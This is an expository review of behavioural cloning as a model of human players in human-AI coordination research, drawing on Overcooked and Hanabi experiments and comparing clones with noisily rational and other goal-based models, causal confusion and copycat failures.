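# Behavioural cloning as a model of human behaviour in human-AI interaction research

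## What a cloned model of a person is and how it is used

Behavioural cloning builds a computer model of a person's behaviour from a record of what the person did. A researcher logs each situation the person faced and the action they took. The researcher then trains a program by supervised learning, which means fitting it to examples that include the right answer, until it outputs much the same actions in the same situations. The resulting model, called a clone, is a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability for each available action in each situation.

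Researchers who build AI agents to work alongside people often use clones in place of people for training and testing. An agent that learns by trial and error needs far more practice than any volunteer will sit through. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) also describes tests with people as costly and hard to reproduce. A clone is cheap and available at any hour, and the probabilities it assigns to actions stay the same from one test to the next. How far results obtained with a clone carry over to the people it represents is still an open question.

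Behavioural cloning began as a way to automate skilled work. Its history usually starts with a road-following neural network at Carnegie Mellon University, which Pomerleau described in *ALVINN* (1988), although he trained that first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images with calculated steering directions. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), he trained the network on about five minutes of a person's steering. In 1992 Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie logged three people flying a flight simulator, 30 flights each, and turned the logs into autopilot rules. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes that experiment and calls the early clones "brittle". *Behavioural Cloning*, a short description from the University of New South Wales, also lists container cranes and manufacturing lines as applications.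 In all of these the clone took over the operator's controls. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues instead cloned people playing a cooking game and used the clones as partners for an AI agent. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls this the "canonical way" to get agents that collaborate well with people.

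### Two cooperative games

Much of the evidence comes from two games, and the results make little sense without their rules.

The first is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, which Carroll and colleagues built for their experiments. Two cooks move around a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. At every time step, each cook chooses one of six actions: move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile the cook is facing. Both players see the whole kitchen, so the main difficulty is coordinating with the partner.

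Five kitchens recur in the literature. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for some tasks than for others. Coordination Ring is a loop where the cooks must get past each other. Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can deliver a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the best plan, though not obvious, is to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it. Some researchers change the details. For example, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, use tomatoes and count deliveries instead of points.

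Hanabi is a card game in which all the players win or lose together. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI because players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees every hand but their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order.

- Give a hint, which means naming a colour or a number and pointing out every card in one teammate's hand that matches it. This uses up one of eight shared tokens.
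- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card. If it does not fit on a stack, the team loses one of three lives.

The maximum score is 25, and a team that loses its third life scores zero. Much of the earlier research instead counted the cards played up to that point, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

Eight hint tokens are too few for players to tell everyone what they hold, so experienced players rely on conventions, shared habits that let a move convey more than its literal content. If a teammate points out a single red card early in the game, the holder can infer that it is playable, since there would otherwise be little reason to mention it. A partner who doesn't share the convention may misread the same hint and lose the team a life.

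### From recordings to a policy

Carroll and colleagues discarded games that were too short or very badly played, which left 12 to 17 recorded games per kitchen, each played by a pair of people and about 1,200 time steps long. They split each recording into two single-player ones, giving roughly 36,000 pairs of situation and action per kitchen. They described each situation by 64 numbers, such as the distance from the cook to the nearest onion, the nearest dish and the other cook. In Hanabi, an earlier hint changes what a later one means, so Dizdarević and colleagues give their clone the history of everything the player has seen and done, not just the current state of the table.

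Write the policy as $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$: the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters, here the weights of a neural network. Training means changing $\theta$ to make the recorded actions more probable. The usual measure of how badly the policy is doing is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over $N$ recorded pairs:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

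*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), a mathematical study of the method, uses the same quantity, summed over recorded runs and time steps but not divided by $N$.

Take one decision. A cook stands in front of a pot with an onion, and suppose for simplicity that only three actions are possible: interact, stand still, or step left. The clone gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The recording shows that the person interacted. The correct answer therefore counts as 1 and the other two as 0, and the loss for this decision is

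$$-(1 \cdot \ln 0.6 + 0 \cdot \ln 0.3 + 0 \cdot \ln 0.1) = -\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$$

If the person had stepped left, the loss would have been $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$, because the loss is higher when the model gave the person's action a lower probability. A training step that raises the probability of interacting from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the loss on the original example, where the person interacted, to about 0.22.

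The loss usually can't reach zero across a whole dataset, because people act differently in situations that the model can't distinguish. Suppose that in ten such situations, people interacted six times, stood still three times and stepped left once. The average loss is then lowest, at about 0.90, when the clone gives these actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A perfectly fitted clone therefore reproduces the proportions in the data, including people's mistakes. The formula has no term for the game's score or for anything that happens after the action.

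### Predicting an action and playing a game

A researcher can test a clone in two ways, and it is easy to take success at one for success at the other.

One way to test a clone is to hold back some recordings from training and measure the loss on them. Every situation in this test is one that a person actually reached, and a wrong prediction doesn't change the next situation, which still comes from the recording. The other way is to let the clone play. This is called a closed loop, because the clone's actions determine the situations it meets next. A wrong action can therefore lead to a situation that no recorded player ever reached.

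A clone can predict people's moves well and still play badly with a partner, as happened in the cooperative card game Hanabi. Dizdarević and colleagues released a small set of 1,858 two-player games between people, who averaged 23.37 points out of 25. Of the agents they tested under the same data limit, a clone trained on that set had both the lowest loss on unseen human moves (0.86) and the lowest score. It averaged 2.12 points over 1,000 games with the challenge's standard partners, with a median of zero. An agent trained by off-belief learning, a method that uses no human data, predicted people less well (a loss of 1.33) but averaged 21.04 points.

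This is partly due to the scoring rule, under which three misplays reduce the score to zero, and partly due to the shortage of data. Clones that the same researchers trained on 101,096 games averaged about 19 points when playing with copies of themselves, but still scored zero in 11 to 18 per cent of games, depending on the clone. More data helps a great deal, but a clone with a low prediction loss can still play badly.

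When Pomerleau switched to human drivers, he saw that one cause of the trouble was that a person who steers down the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back there. He therefore shifted each camera image sideways by various amounts, making 14 extra images of a van out of position, and corrected the steering direction for each. The clones in the cooking game had a milder version of the same problem. They sometimes got stuck, for instance when they kept walking into each other, so Carroll and colleagues added a hand-written rule that made a clone take a random action after three time steps in the same position. How fast such errors grow depends on the length of the task and on what the partner does.

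### Turning a two-player problem into a one-player problem

The standard way to train a game-playing agent without human data is self-play, in which the agent practises with copies of itself. This worked for chess and Go, but in cooperative games it tends to produce conventions that only the copies share. Strouse and colleagues give the example of two agents who meet face to face and must pass each other. They can pass on either side as long as their choices fit together, so an agent that only ever meets itself has no reason to learn more than one way of passing and is unprepared for a person who steps the other way. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that had come to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human would immediately understand.

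The alternative is to choose a partner, hold it fixed, and train the agent to score as highly as possible with that partner. The policy that achieves this is called the best response. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, set out why fixing the partner makes the problem so much simpler. Let $s$ be the current situation, $a$ the agent's action and $b$ the partner's. The rules of the game give the probability of the next situation, $P(s' \mid s, a, b)$. As long as $b$ comes from someone who is also learning, the agent faces a moving target. Put in a frozen clone $\hat{\pi}_H$ and the partner's choice averages out:

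$$P'(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \hat{\pi}_H(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

The partner has vanished from the left-hand side. With the cook from the earlier example as the partner, the agent faces a kitchen in which there is a 60 per cent chance that an onion goes into the pot at the next step, much as it might face a kitchen with an unreliable conveyor belt. What remains is an ordinary one-player problem, and ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a reward) can search for the policy with the highest expected total:

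$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, b_t)\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi,\quad b_t \sim \hat{\pi}_H$$

Here $R$ is the shared reward and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The same reduction works if the partner's behaviour depends on the history of play, but the one-player problem then has a hidden part that the agent must infer from what it observes.

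The drawback is that $\pi^{*}$ is the best response to the clone. Knott and colleagues state that it is useful with a person only if the clone is sufficiently close to the person's real policy. A frozen clone also never adapts to the agent, whereas people do. Carroll and colleagues noticed players learning their partner's habits mid-game and getting out of its way.

### Partner, judge and raw material

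The first of three uses for a clone is as a frozen partner for training another agent. Carroll and colleagues got the best results by starting the agent with a copy of itself and gradually replacing the copy with the clone. The resulting agent learns to play as the person's partner, so it is not a model of the person. In the two-player Hanabi challenge, the best response to a clone averaged 19.41 points, against 2.12 for a plain clone, but it predicted human moves far less well, with a loss of 10.82, more than twelve times the clone's.

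The second use is as a human proxy, which stands in for people when the finished agent is tested. Using the same clone for training and testing would be a weak test, so Carroll and colleagues split their recordings in two, using one half to train a clone as the training partner and the other half to train a clone as the proxy. They trained several candidates for each role and picked a pair by hand so that the proxy scored slightly higher than the training partner, reasoning that a clone normally does worse than the people it copies. Strouse and colleagues split their data the same way, with only five recorded games per kitchen.

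The split offers limited protection because both clones come from the same pool of players, the same 64 numbers and the same training method, so they are likely to share their faults. Carroll and colleagues concede that the training clone is "in all likelihood" closer to the proxy than to a real human. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) still reports scores with a cloned partner beside scores with human participants, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still gives results with human proxies on the five original kitchens.

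Third, a clone can be the starting point for a stronger player. Hu and colleagues start from a clone of Hanabi players and use look-ahead search to find better moves, with a penalty for straying from what the clone would do. Dizdarević and colleagues do something similar with reinforcement learning. Both methods are meant to remove the clone's blunders while keeping the human conventions.

Researchers can also use cloning both to train an agent and to evaluate it. The standard partners in the Hanabi challenge are anchored policies of this kind, built on clones of more than 100,000 games and used as proxies to grade other researchers' agents. An agent trained on a clone of the small public dataset can then be graded by these proxies without any person playing after the original games were recorded. Dizdarević and colleagues say that the ultimate validation of their proxies, direct play with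 human participants, is still to be done.

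## Why researchers clone actions instead of modelling goals

Behavioural cloning models a person by copying what they do, while the main alternative models what they want. This alternative uses a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes according to a goal, and predicts that the person will mostly choose actions that score well. When the goal is unknown, researchers can use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate it from recorded behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts the two approaches with a driver at a junction. A clone learns to turn right there. With inverse reinforcement learning, researchers look for features of the driver's route that explain the turn, and those features may also predict turns at junctions where nobody recorded the driver.

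### What cloning spares the researcher

The goal in *Overcooked* is easy to state because the game awards points for soup, but a driver's goal mixes speed, comfort, safety and politeness in unknown proportions. Even when the goal is known, the researcher still has to decide how people fall short of it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) calls this choice "a big assumption" and warns that a wrong one can lead to arbitrarily bad performance. Suppose a student keeps putting off an essay. A researcher who blames impatience will predict that a small immediate reward will get the student started, but that prediction may well fail if the student has misjudged how long the essay will take. A researcher who clones the student's behaviour doesn't need to know the cause of the delay and needs only a record of what the student did and when.

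Modelling people's mistakes accurately matters more in cooperation than in competition. Carroll and colleagues show why with two small games. In the competitive game, the AI picks the move that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, but the opponent makes a mistake and the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, the AI picks the move that leads to 8 points if its partner also chooses well, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1 point, the worst result in the game.

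Many of these mistakes also follow a pattern. *Demonstration Sidetracks* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used data from 40 participants to study how non-experts demonstrate tasks to a robot. It found that their departures from the best course of action were systematic, although earlier research had often treated them as random noise. Because a clone reproduces the mistakes in its data, it can pick up a pattern like this without anyone having to name it.

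Cloning is also simple to implement. Choosing among six actions is an ordinary classification problem, and a small network is often enough. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) cloned a pedestrian and a driver using networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each, whose inputs were little more than positions, speeds and the pedestrian's heading. It trained and evaluated these clones on the same small dataset, so its evaluation can't show how well they would predict new encounters. A trained clone can also serve as a frozen partner for an agent learning by reinforcement. Carroll and colleagues chose cloning because they wanted the simplest human model available, reasoning that if a naive model already improved the agent, more sophisticated ones would too.

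The drawback of cloning is that it needs a lot of data. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes imitation as effective when data is abundant and the model only has to handle situations like those in the data. In *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022), which used no hand-designed descriptions of the kitchen, agents trained with plain clones performed even worse with simulated humans than self-play agents did. Starting the clone from a near-optimal player instead of from scratch fixed this.

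### The noisily rational model

The most common goal-based model allows for mistakes but treats them as random. Researchers call it the noisily rational model, or Boltzmann rationality. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, meaning the total reward the person can expect afterwards. Then

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a')\big)}$$

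The number $\beta$ measures how rational the person is. At $\beta = 0$ the person is equally likely to choose any action, and as $\beta$ grows they become almost certain to choose the best one.

When the goal is known, this model needs no recordings of people doing the task, and a researcher can apply it to a new kitchen by recomputing the values. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) cites successful uses in which a robot infers a person's goal while helping them reach it.

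Its weakness is habit, which Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate with a commuter who has three routes to work. To put numbers on their example, suppose that route B is the quickest, A takes two minutes longer and C four minutes longer. Count each extra minute as a loss of one point and set $\beta$ to 0.5. The three exponentials, measured relative to B, are

$$e^{0} = 1, \qquad e^{-1} \approx 0.37, \qquad e^{-2} \approx 0.14$$

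Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 67 per cent for B, 24 per cent for A and 9 per cent for C.

Suppose the commuter takes A four days running. The model draws each day's choice independently, so the chance of this is $0.245^4$, or about 1 in 280, and the predicted chance of B on the fifth day is still 67 per cent. Making the commuter less rational doesn't help much. Even at $\beta = 0$, the probability of A is only one third, and the chance of four days of A in a row is 1 in 81. No positive value of $\beta$ makes A more likely than B.

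Laidlaw and Dragan state the general result. Under the noisily rational model, once the current situation is known, earlier actions carry no information about the next one:

$$P(a_t \mid s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t) = P(a_t \mid s_t)$$

A clone trained on this commuter's four days would predict A almost every time. If it were trained on many commuters instead, it would learn the group's average, and it too would miss the individual's habit unless its input included each person's past choices.

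One way to patch the goal-based model is to let $\beta$ vary with the situation, as Lerner (2024) does in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, so that a person can be careful in one place and careless in another. But as long as $\beta$ is positive, the best action is still the most probable. Another way is to conclude that the commuter likes route A and raise its reward. That would work here, but Laidlaw and Dragan point out that a reward function flexible enough to explain any behaviour becomes equivalent to imitation learning, so the model no longer has the advantage of needing little data.

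### Testing both approaches on simulated drivers

The usefulness of a theory of human choice depends on how accurate it is and how much data is available to predict behaviour without it. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues (2019) varied both factors in a driving simulation with no human participants. A robot car starts behind a simulated driver and gets a large reward for making progress. Its best manoeuvre is to edge out just far enough that the driver makes room.

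The simulated driver plans five steps ahead, weighing up closeness to the other car, position in the lane, progress, smooth control and staying on the road. Choudhury and colleagues compared four ways for the robot to learn to deal with this driver:

- The goal model comes with the correct list of things the driver cares about and the correct planning method. It uses inverse reinforcement learning on recorded drives to estimate how much each thing matters.
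- The offline network is a neural network that predicts the driver's actions and learns from the same recordings. This is behavioural cloning in all but name.
- The interactive network is similar, but the researchers alternate between fitting it and letting the robot drive near the human car to collect new data.
- The model-free learner has no model of the driver and learns to drive by trial and error.

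The goal model earned the most reward and needed the least data, as expected when its assumptions were exactly right. The offline network never learned to overtake. According to the researchers, this is because a robot planning with the network drives differently from the recorded cars, and so provokes reactions that the recordings don't contain. The interactive network almost caught up with the goal model, but needed about 100 times as much data. The model-free learner needed several orders of magnitude more data than the networks and still did worse.

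Choudhury and colleagues then changed the driver in seven ways without telling the goal model, and compared it with the interactive network.

| Change to the simulated driver | Result |
|---|---|
| Cannot see cars in its blind spots | Goal model ahead, with less data |
| Dislikes having a car in its blind spot | Goal model ahead, with less data |
| Swerves away if the robot turns slightly towards its lane | Goal model ahead, with less data |
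| Can steer and accelerate only half as hard | Both do worse, goal model still ahead |
| Judges distance differently beside a car and behind it | Network ahead after about 900 samples |
| Plans one step ahead instead of five | Network ahead after about 500 samples |
| Drives slowly and stops dead if a car comes close behind | Network far ahead |

The first three results make the goal model look better than it is, because the changes to the driver rarely affected what the driver did. A robot overtaking from behind, for instance, is almost never in the driver's blind spot. With the short-sighted driver, the goal model stopped improving at about 250 samples, while the network kept improving. But when the researchers trained both models on the original driver and tested them on the seven altered drivers without retraining, the goal model did better with all seven.

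The network that overtook the goal model had fresh data from its own encounters with the driver, which a clone trained on old recordings does not have, so its success is weaker support for cloning than it first appears. Choudhury and colleagues concluded that recordings of people interacting with each other might not be enough for a model with no built-in theory of mind (a set of assumptions about how another agent makes decisions). Carroll and colleagues trained their cooking clones on such recordings, and they suggest adding a theory of mind as one remedy for a clone's errors in unfamiliar situations.

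The experiment also can't show how often real drivers behave like the panicking one. The researchers invented the departures from the theory and warn that real ones may look different.

### A probability distribution over whole policies

Laidlaw and Dragan tried to keep the goal and still account for habits. Their Boltzmann policy distribution applies the exponential formula to complete policies instead of to courses of action:

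$$p(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, J(\pi)\big)$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward for a person following policy $\pi$. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but a person with a slightly bad policy keeps following it.

In a simplified version of the commuter example, there are only three policies: always A, always B and always C. Scoring each policy by its average day gives the same starting probabilities as before, 24, 67 and 9 per cent. But the first morning on route A now rules out the other two policies, so the prediction for the next day is A. The full distribution also includes people who mix their routes, so in practice the evidence builds up over several days.

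A kitchen allows far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes the current situation and 1,000 random numbers, which stay fixed for a whole game. Each draw of the numbers produces a different simulated person. Training rewards the network for producing simulated people who score well and differ from one another. In a simpler test with only two random numbers, a simulated person walks around an obstacle to pick apples. One number came to control the person's route to the tree, and the other controlled the route back.

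To predict real players, the researchers sampled 50,000 of these policies, recorded a game from each, and trained a second network to predict the next action from the game so far. At test time, the network could adjust to a player within a game of about three minutes. The training used no human recordings, but it did require a known reward function, a simulator, and a setting that made consistent people more likely than erratic ones.

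On Carroll and colleagues' recordings from three kitchens, the policy distribution predicted people's actions nearly as well as a clone, while the noisily rational model and a self-play agent did no better than random guessing. But standing still accounts for most of the actions in these recordings, so a model can score well by predicting that people will do nothing. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those actions out, the noisily rational model did better, though still worse than the clone and the policy distribution. The clone also picked the right action slightly more often than the policy distribution did.

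In another check, the researchers removed the reward and started from random policies. The resulting model seemed to predict about as well as the clone, but it predicted poorly once they excluded standing still. Including the goal therefore contributed something beyond the ability to adapt to a player.

To test collaboration, Laidlaw and Dragan trained agents to partner with each human model, then paired them with a human proxy. Agents trained with the policy distribution beat those trained with the noisily rational model in all three kitchens, and did nearly as well as those trained with a clone. Giving the agents a memory of their partner's earlier actions made little difference, which is surprising for a method built around habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect this is because agents with memory are hard to train.

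The proxy was a clone, which probably gave the clone-trained agents an advantage, so the collaboration test can't show which human model produces better partners for people. The prediction results are more reliable and suggest that cloning's main advantage over noisy rationality is that it captures consistent behaviour, which a goal-based model can also do if designed to.

### Adversarial imitation

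Generative adversarial imitation learning is an alternative to cloning that also copies behaviour without assuming a goal. It trains a policy alongside a second network, which learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from recorded human behaviour. The policy acts in the simulator and is rewarded when the second network classifies its behaviour as human, so it also trains on situations that its own actions create.

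Carroll and colleagues report that clones performed better than the adversarial method in preliminary experiments, even though that method might be expected to handle unfamiliar situations better. They used cloning from then on, but they describe the comparison in one sentence and give no figures. Laidlaw and Dragan later tried the adversarial method on the same recordings and found that it predicted people about as well as cloning or slightly worse. They tested only prediction, so whether the adversarial method makes a better partner over a whole game remains unclear. Still, researchers had little reason to take on its extra complexity.

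### More recent alternatives

Some newer goal-based models include limits on how people think. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) drops the usual assumption that people plan indefinitely far ahead and lets the planning distance depend on the situation. The model's top prediction matched the person's action 64.7 per cent of the time in a pedestrian crossing task, against 54.9 per cent for standard adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, and 71.8 against 62.9 per cent in highway overtaking. These gains show how much accuracy a goal-based model can lose through an unrealistic assumption about planning, but they don't show that the approach beats cloning, because the comparison was with another goal-based model.

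In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared cloning with goal inference and with their own method, ROTE. They argue that much everyday behaviour follows a script, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing, and can be predicted without a large dataset or a theory of the person's desires. ROTE uses a language model to write many short Python programs that could have produced the behaviour seen so far. It gives more weight to programs that match the observed actions, allowing for occasional errors, and combines the predictions of the best ones. If a household robot picks up a toy and puts it on a chair, for example, a program for moving toys to chairs gains weight. Like Laidlaw and Dragan's method, ROTE narrows down a set of complete policies as it observes more behaviour.

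Jha and colleagues report that ROTE was up to 50 per cent more accurate than the alternatives, which included a clone and a system that uses a language model to infer beliefs and goals. But in their grid-world test, the methods had to predict ten hand-written programs. This suits a method that searches for programs, much as Choudhury and colleagues' original driver suited the goal model. Their study with people is more relevant. ROTE again beat the other methods and predicted people's actions about as accurately as human observers did. However, the people in that study acted alone in the grid world, so they did not have to adjust to a partner.

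## What fitting actions assumes about people

With behavioural cloning, a researcher doesn't have to specify what people want, but the method still relies on assumptions about how they behave. These assumptions don't appear in the training formula, but they become important when the clone takes a person's place.

In the list below, $A_t$ is the person's action at time step $t$, and $S_t$ is the recorded situation, the numbers the clone receives as input. $A \perp B \mid C$ means that once we know $C$, learning $B$ gives no further information about $A$.

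1. The recorded situation contains everything the person acted on. If $U_t$ stands for whatever else the person saw, remembered or wanted, then $A_t \perp U_t \mid S_t$.
2. The person's policy does not change over time, so $P(A_t = a \mid S_t = s)$ is the same for every $t$.
3. The person treats an AI partner as they treated the recorded partner. If $K$ is the kind of partner, then $A_t \perp K \mid S_t$.
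4. A researcher can pool recordings of different people. If $I$ is the person's identity, then $A_t \perp I \mid S_t$.
5. The recorded people represent those the agent will meet. If $G$ marks which of the two groups a person belongs to, then $A_t \perp G \mid S_t$.

The *Overcooked* clones strain all five assumptions. Their 64 input numbers include nothing about earlier moves. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled the human policy as fixed, although people adapt as they play. Later experiments with human partners confirm this adaptation. Every recording shows two people playing together, but the finished agent is not a person. The researchers recruited players from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and pooled their games. They discarded some games, including those that scored below roughly what one person could score alone, so the clones learned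 little from the weakest pairs, though an agent may well meet players like them.

If the first assumption were literally true, the next three would follow, because time, partner and identity can only affect an action through something the person sees, remembers or wants. But no list of inputs includes everything a person sees, remembers and wants. A clone can still predict well because it averages over the missing inputs, and the average is correct as long as the mix of those inputs stays the same. Its predictions become less reliable when it makes several choices in a row, or when the missing inputs no longer relate to the recorded situation as they did in the data.

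### Averaging over people who differ

In the loop-shaped Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually expected everyone to move in one particular direction, but Carroll and colleagues found that people had no such preference. People would show no preference on average if each person picked a direction afresh every time, but also if half always went clockwise and half always went anticlockwise.

Take the second population, and train a clone that sees only the cook's current position. It learns to choose each direction half the time. Over five independent choices, the probability that it goes the same way every time is

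$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{16}$$

Every real person is consistent in every run, so 15 out of 16 runs of the clone show behaviour that nobody in the population shows. The prediction loss does not reveal this, because it would be the same if people really did choose at random each time. The loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per choice, which is the lowest that any model with this input can reach, so more recordings would not change it.

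Suppose the team benefits whenever the agent goes the same way as its partner. An agent trained with this clone won't learn to follow its partner's earlier choices, because it matches 2.5 choices out of 5 on average whatever it does. With a real person, it would match 4.5 out of 5 on average by guessing once and then following the direction it has seen.

Adding the previous choice to the clone's input solves the problem in this simple case. The first choice is still a coin toss, but after that the clone always continues in the same direction, and its average loss over five choices falls from 0.69 to 0.14. The previous choice alone is not quite enough if people sometimes depart from their habit. If each person goes their usual way nine times out of ten, then after one clockwise choice there is a 90 per cent chance that the person is a clockwise type, and the chance of another clockwise choice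 is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. After four clockwise choices in a row, it is very close to 0.90. A clone given only the previous choice still uses 0.82, so it switches direction too often after such a run.

The other solution is a hidden "type" variable $z$, which the model draws at the start of a run and then keeps. The probability of a whole run becomes

$$P(a_1, \ldots, a_5 \mid s_1, \ldots, s_5) = \sum_z P(z) \prod_{t=1}^{5} \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z)$$

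The plain clone averages over people before each choice, while this model averages over complete runs. If half the recorded people always go clockwise and the other half never do, this model correctly gives five clockwise choices in a row a probability of one half, whereas the plain clone gives 1 in 32. Both solutions allow for differences between people, but they still assume that the recorded people represent later users. If 90 per cent of later users go clockwise, either model will still go clockwise first only half the time.

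### Confusing causes with their effects

Giving a clone more information to make up for a missing input can make the clone worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a clone that learns to drive from a camera showing both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so in the recordings it predicts braking very well. When the clone drives, the light comes on only after the clone has braked, so a clone that relies on it will not brake for a pedestrian. If the researcher covers the dashboard, the clone has to learn from the pedestrian instead.

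The brake light is an effect of braking, but it also predicts braking in the next frame, because a driver who has just braked usually keeps braking. Cloning estimates $P(A \mid S)$, the probability of an action in situations that people reached by themselves. Reliable behaviour in new situations requires $P(A \mid do(S))$, the probability of the action if someone else, such as a researcher, put the person in that situation. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) proposes this as a new objective for cloning. Switching on the brake light by hand would not make a driver brake, so the light has no influence under this objective.

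De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, controlling a one-legged hopping robot, and playing three Atari games. One clone received the previous action as an extra input, shown in the Atari games as a symbol on the screen. The other received random noise or the original image instead. Both clones learned from the same computer-generated demonstrations and predicted held-out actions almost perfectly, but the clone with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well or never did. In Pong, it scored lower despite having a lower prediction loss.

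They also cite other researchers' driving results from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Adding the car's past route to the input lowered the prediction error on held-out driving from 0.989 to 0.834. But the distance driven fell from about 269 to 145, and the average number of collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5, though collisions varied a lot between runs.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on many different subsets of the inputs, then ran it with various subsets and kept the one that earned the highest reward. On the valley and hopping tasks, this removed most of the disadvantage within tens of runs. Selecting by reward is less suitable for modelling a fallible person, because the inputs that produce the best play may not be the ones the person used. The researchers also tried asking the demonstrator what to do in selected situations. This method suits the purpose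 better, but it requires the demonstrator to stay available, and it did not work on the Atari games.

### Copying the previous action

The misleading clue is often the person's own last action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, give the example of a driver waiting at a red light. Suppose the driver brakes for the first 60 frames of a 100-frame recording and accelerates for the rest. The rule "repeat the last action" then gets 98 of 99 predictions right, but a car that follows it will never leave the light. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that researchers have called this failure the "copycat" problem, the "inertia" problem and causal confusion.

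Wen and colleagues suggest that the copycat problem, in which a clone learns to repeat a person's previous action, arises when the person's successive actions are strongly correlated and the clone can infer the earlier ones from its input. The input doesn't have to list those actions, since two consecutive video frames can show whether a car was braking.

The researchers used six simulated robots to test whether clones were copying their own previous actions. The clones received the positions of the robot's joints but not their speeds, so they needed at least two frames to tell how the robot was moving. The researchers then trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine actions alone. If a clone was copying itself, its actions should be easier to predict than the demonstrator's, and they were for all six robots. For the hopping robot, the prediction error was 0.0086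 for the demonstrator and 0.0011 for the clone. Some clones controlling a running robot never started to move.

Memory still helped on five of the six robots. Clones with two frames earned more there than clones with one, but much less than the demonstrator. On a two-legged walking robot, for instance, the second frame raised the reward from 363 to 592, while the demonstrator earned 2,428.

Wen and colleagues then changed the training to remove information about the previous action, except where it also helped to identify the current one. Combined with a general limit on how much information the network could pass on, this raised the walking robot's reward to 1,296. A version without the general limit raised the hopping robot's reward from 293 to 683, even though its error in predicting held-out actions grew about tenfold. Choosing between the two hopping clones by prediction error would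 therefore have selected the one with the lower reward.

The demonstrators in these experiments were trained agents, and the remedy did not yet help much when the input was images. The danger is still plausible for models of humans. People mostly stand still in the *Overcooked* recordings, so a clone with a memory could get a low loss by predicting that a waiting cook will keep waiting.

### Treating its own actions as evidence

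A clone with a perfect fit and a full memory can still go wrong if the recorded people knew something it doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the correct box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, but not shown where the prize is, correctly predicts that the expert will open each box half the time. Once the expert has opened box 1, the model correctly concludes that the prize is in it.

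Now let the model choose. It picks box 1 at random. If it updates its prediction as it would after an expert's choice, it becomes certain that box 1 holds the prize, and it would have become just as certain about box 2. In fact the chance is still one half. Write $\theta$ for the location of the prize and $a$ for the chosen box. The two calculations are

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = 1, \qquad P(\theta = 1 \mid do(a = 1)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

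The first is right when the expert chose the box, and the second when the model did. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting error a self-delusion.

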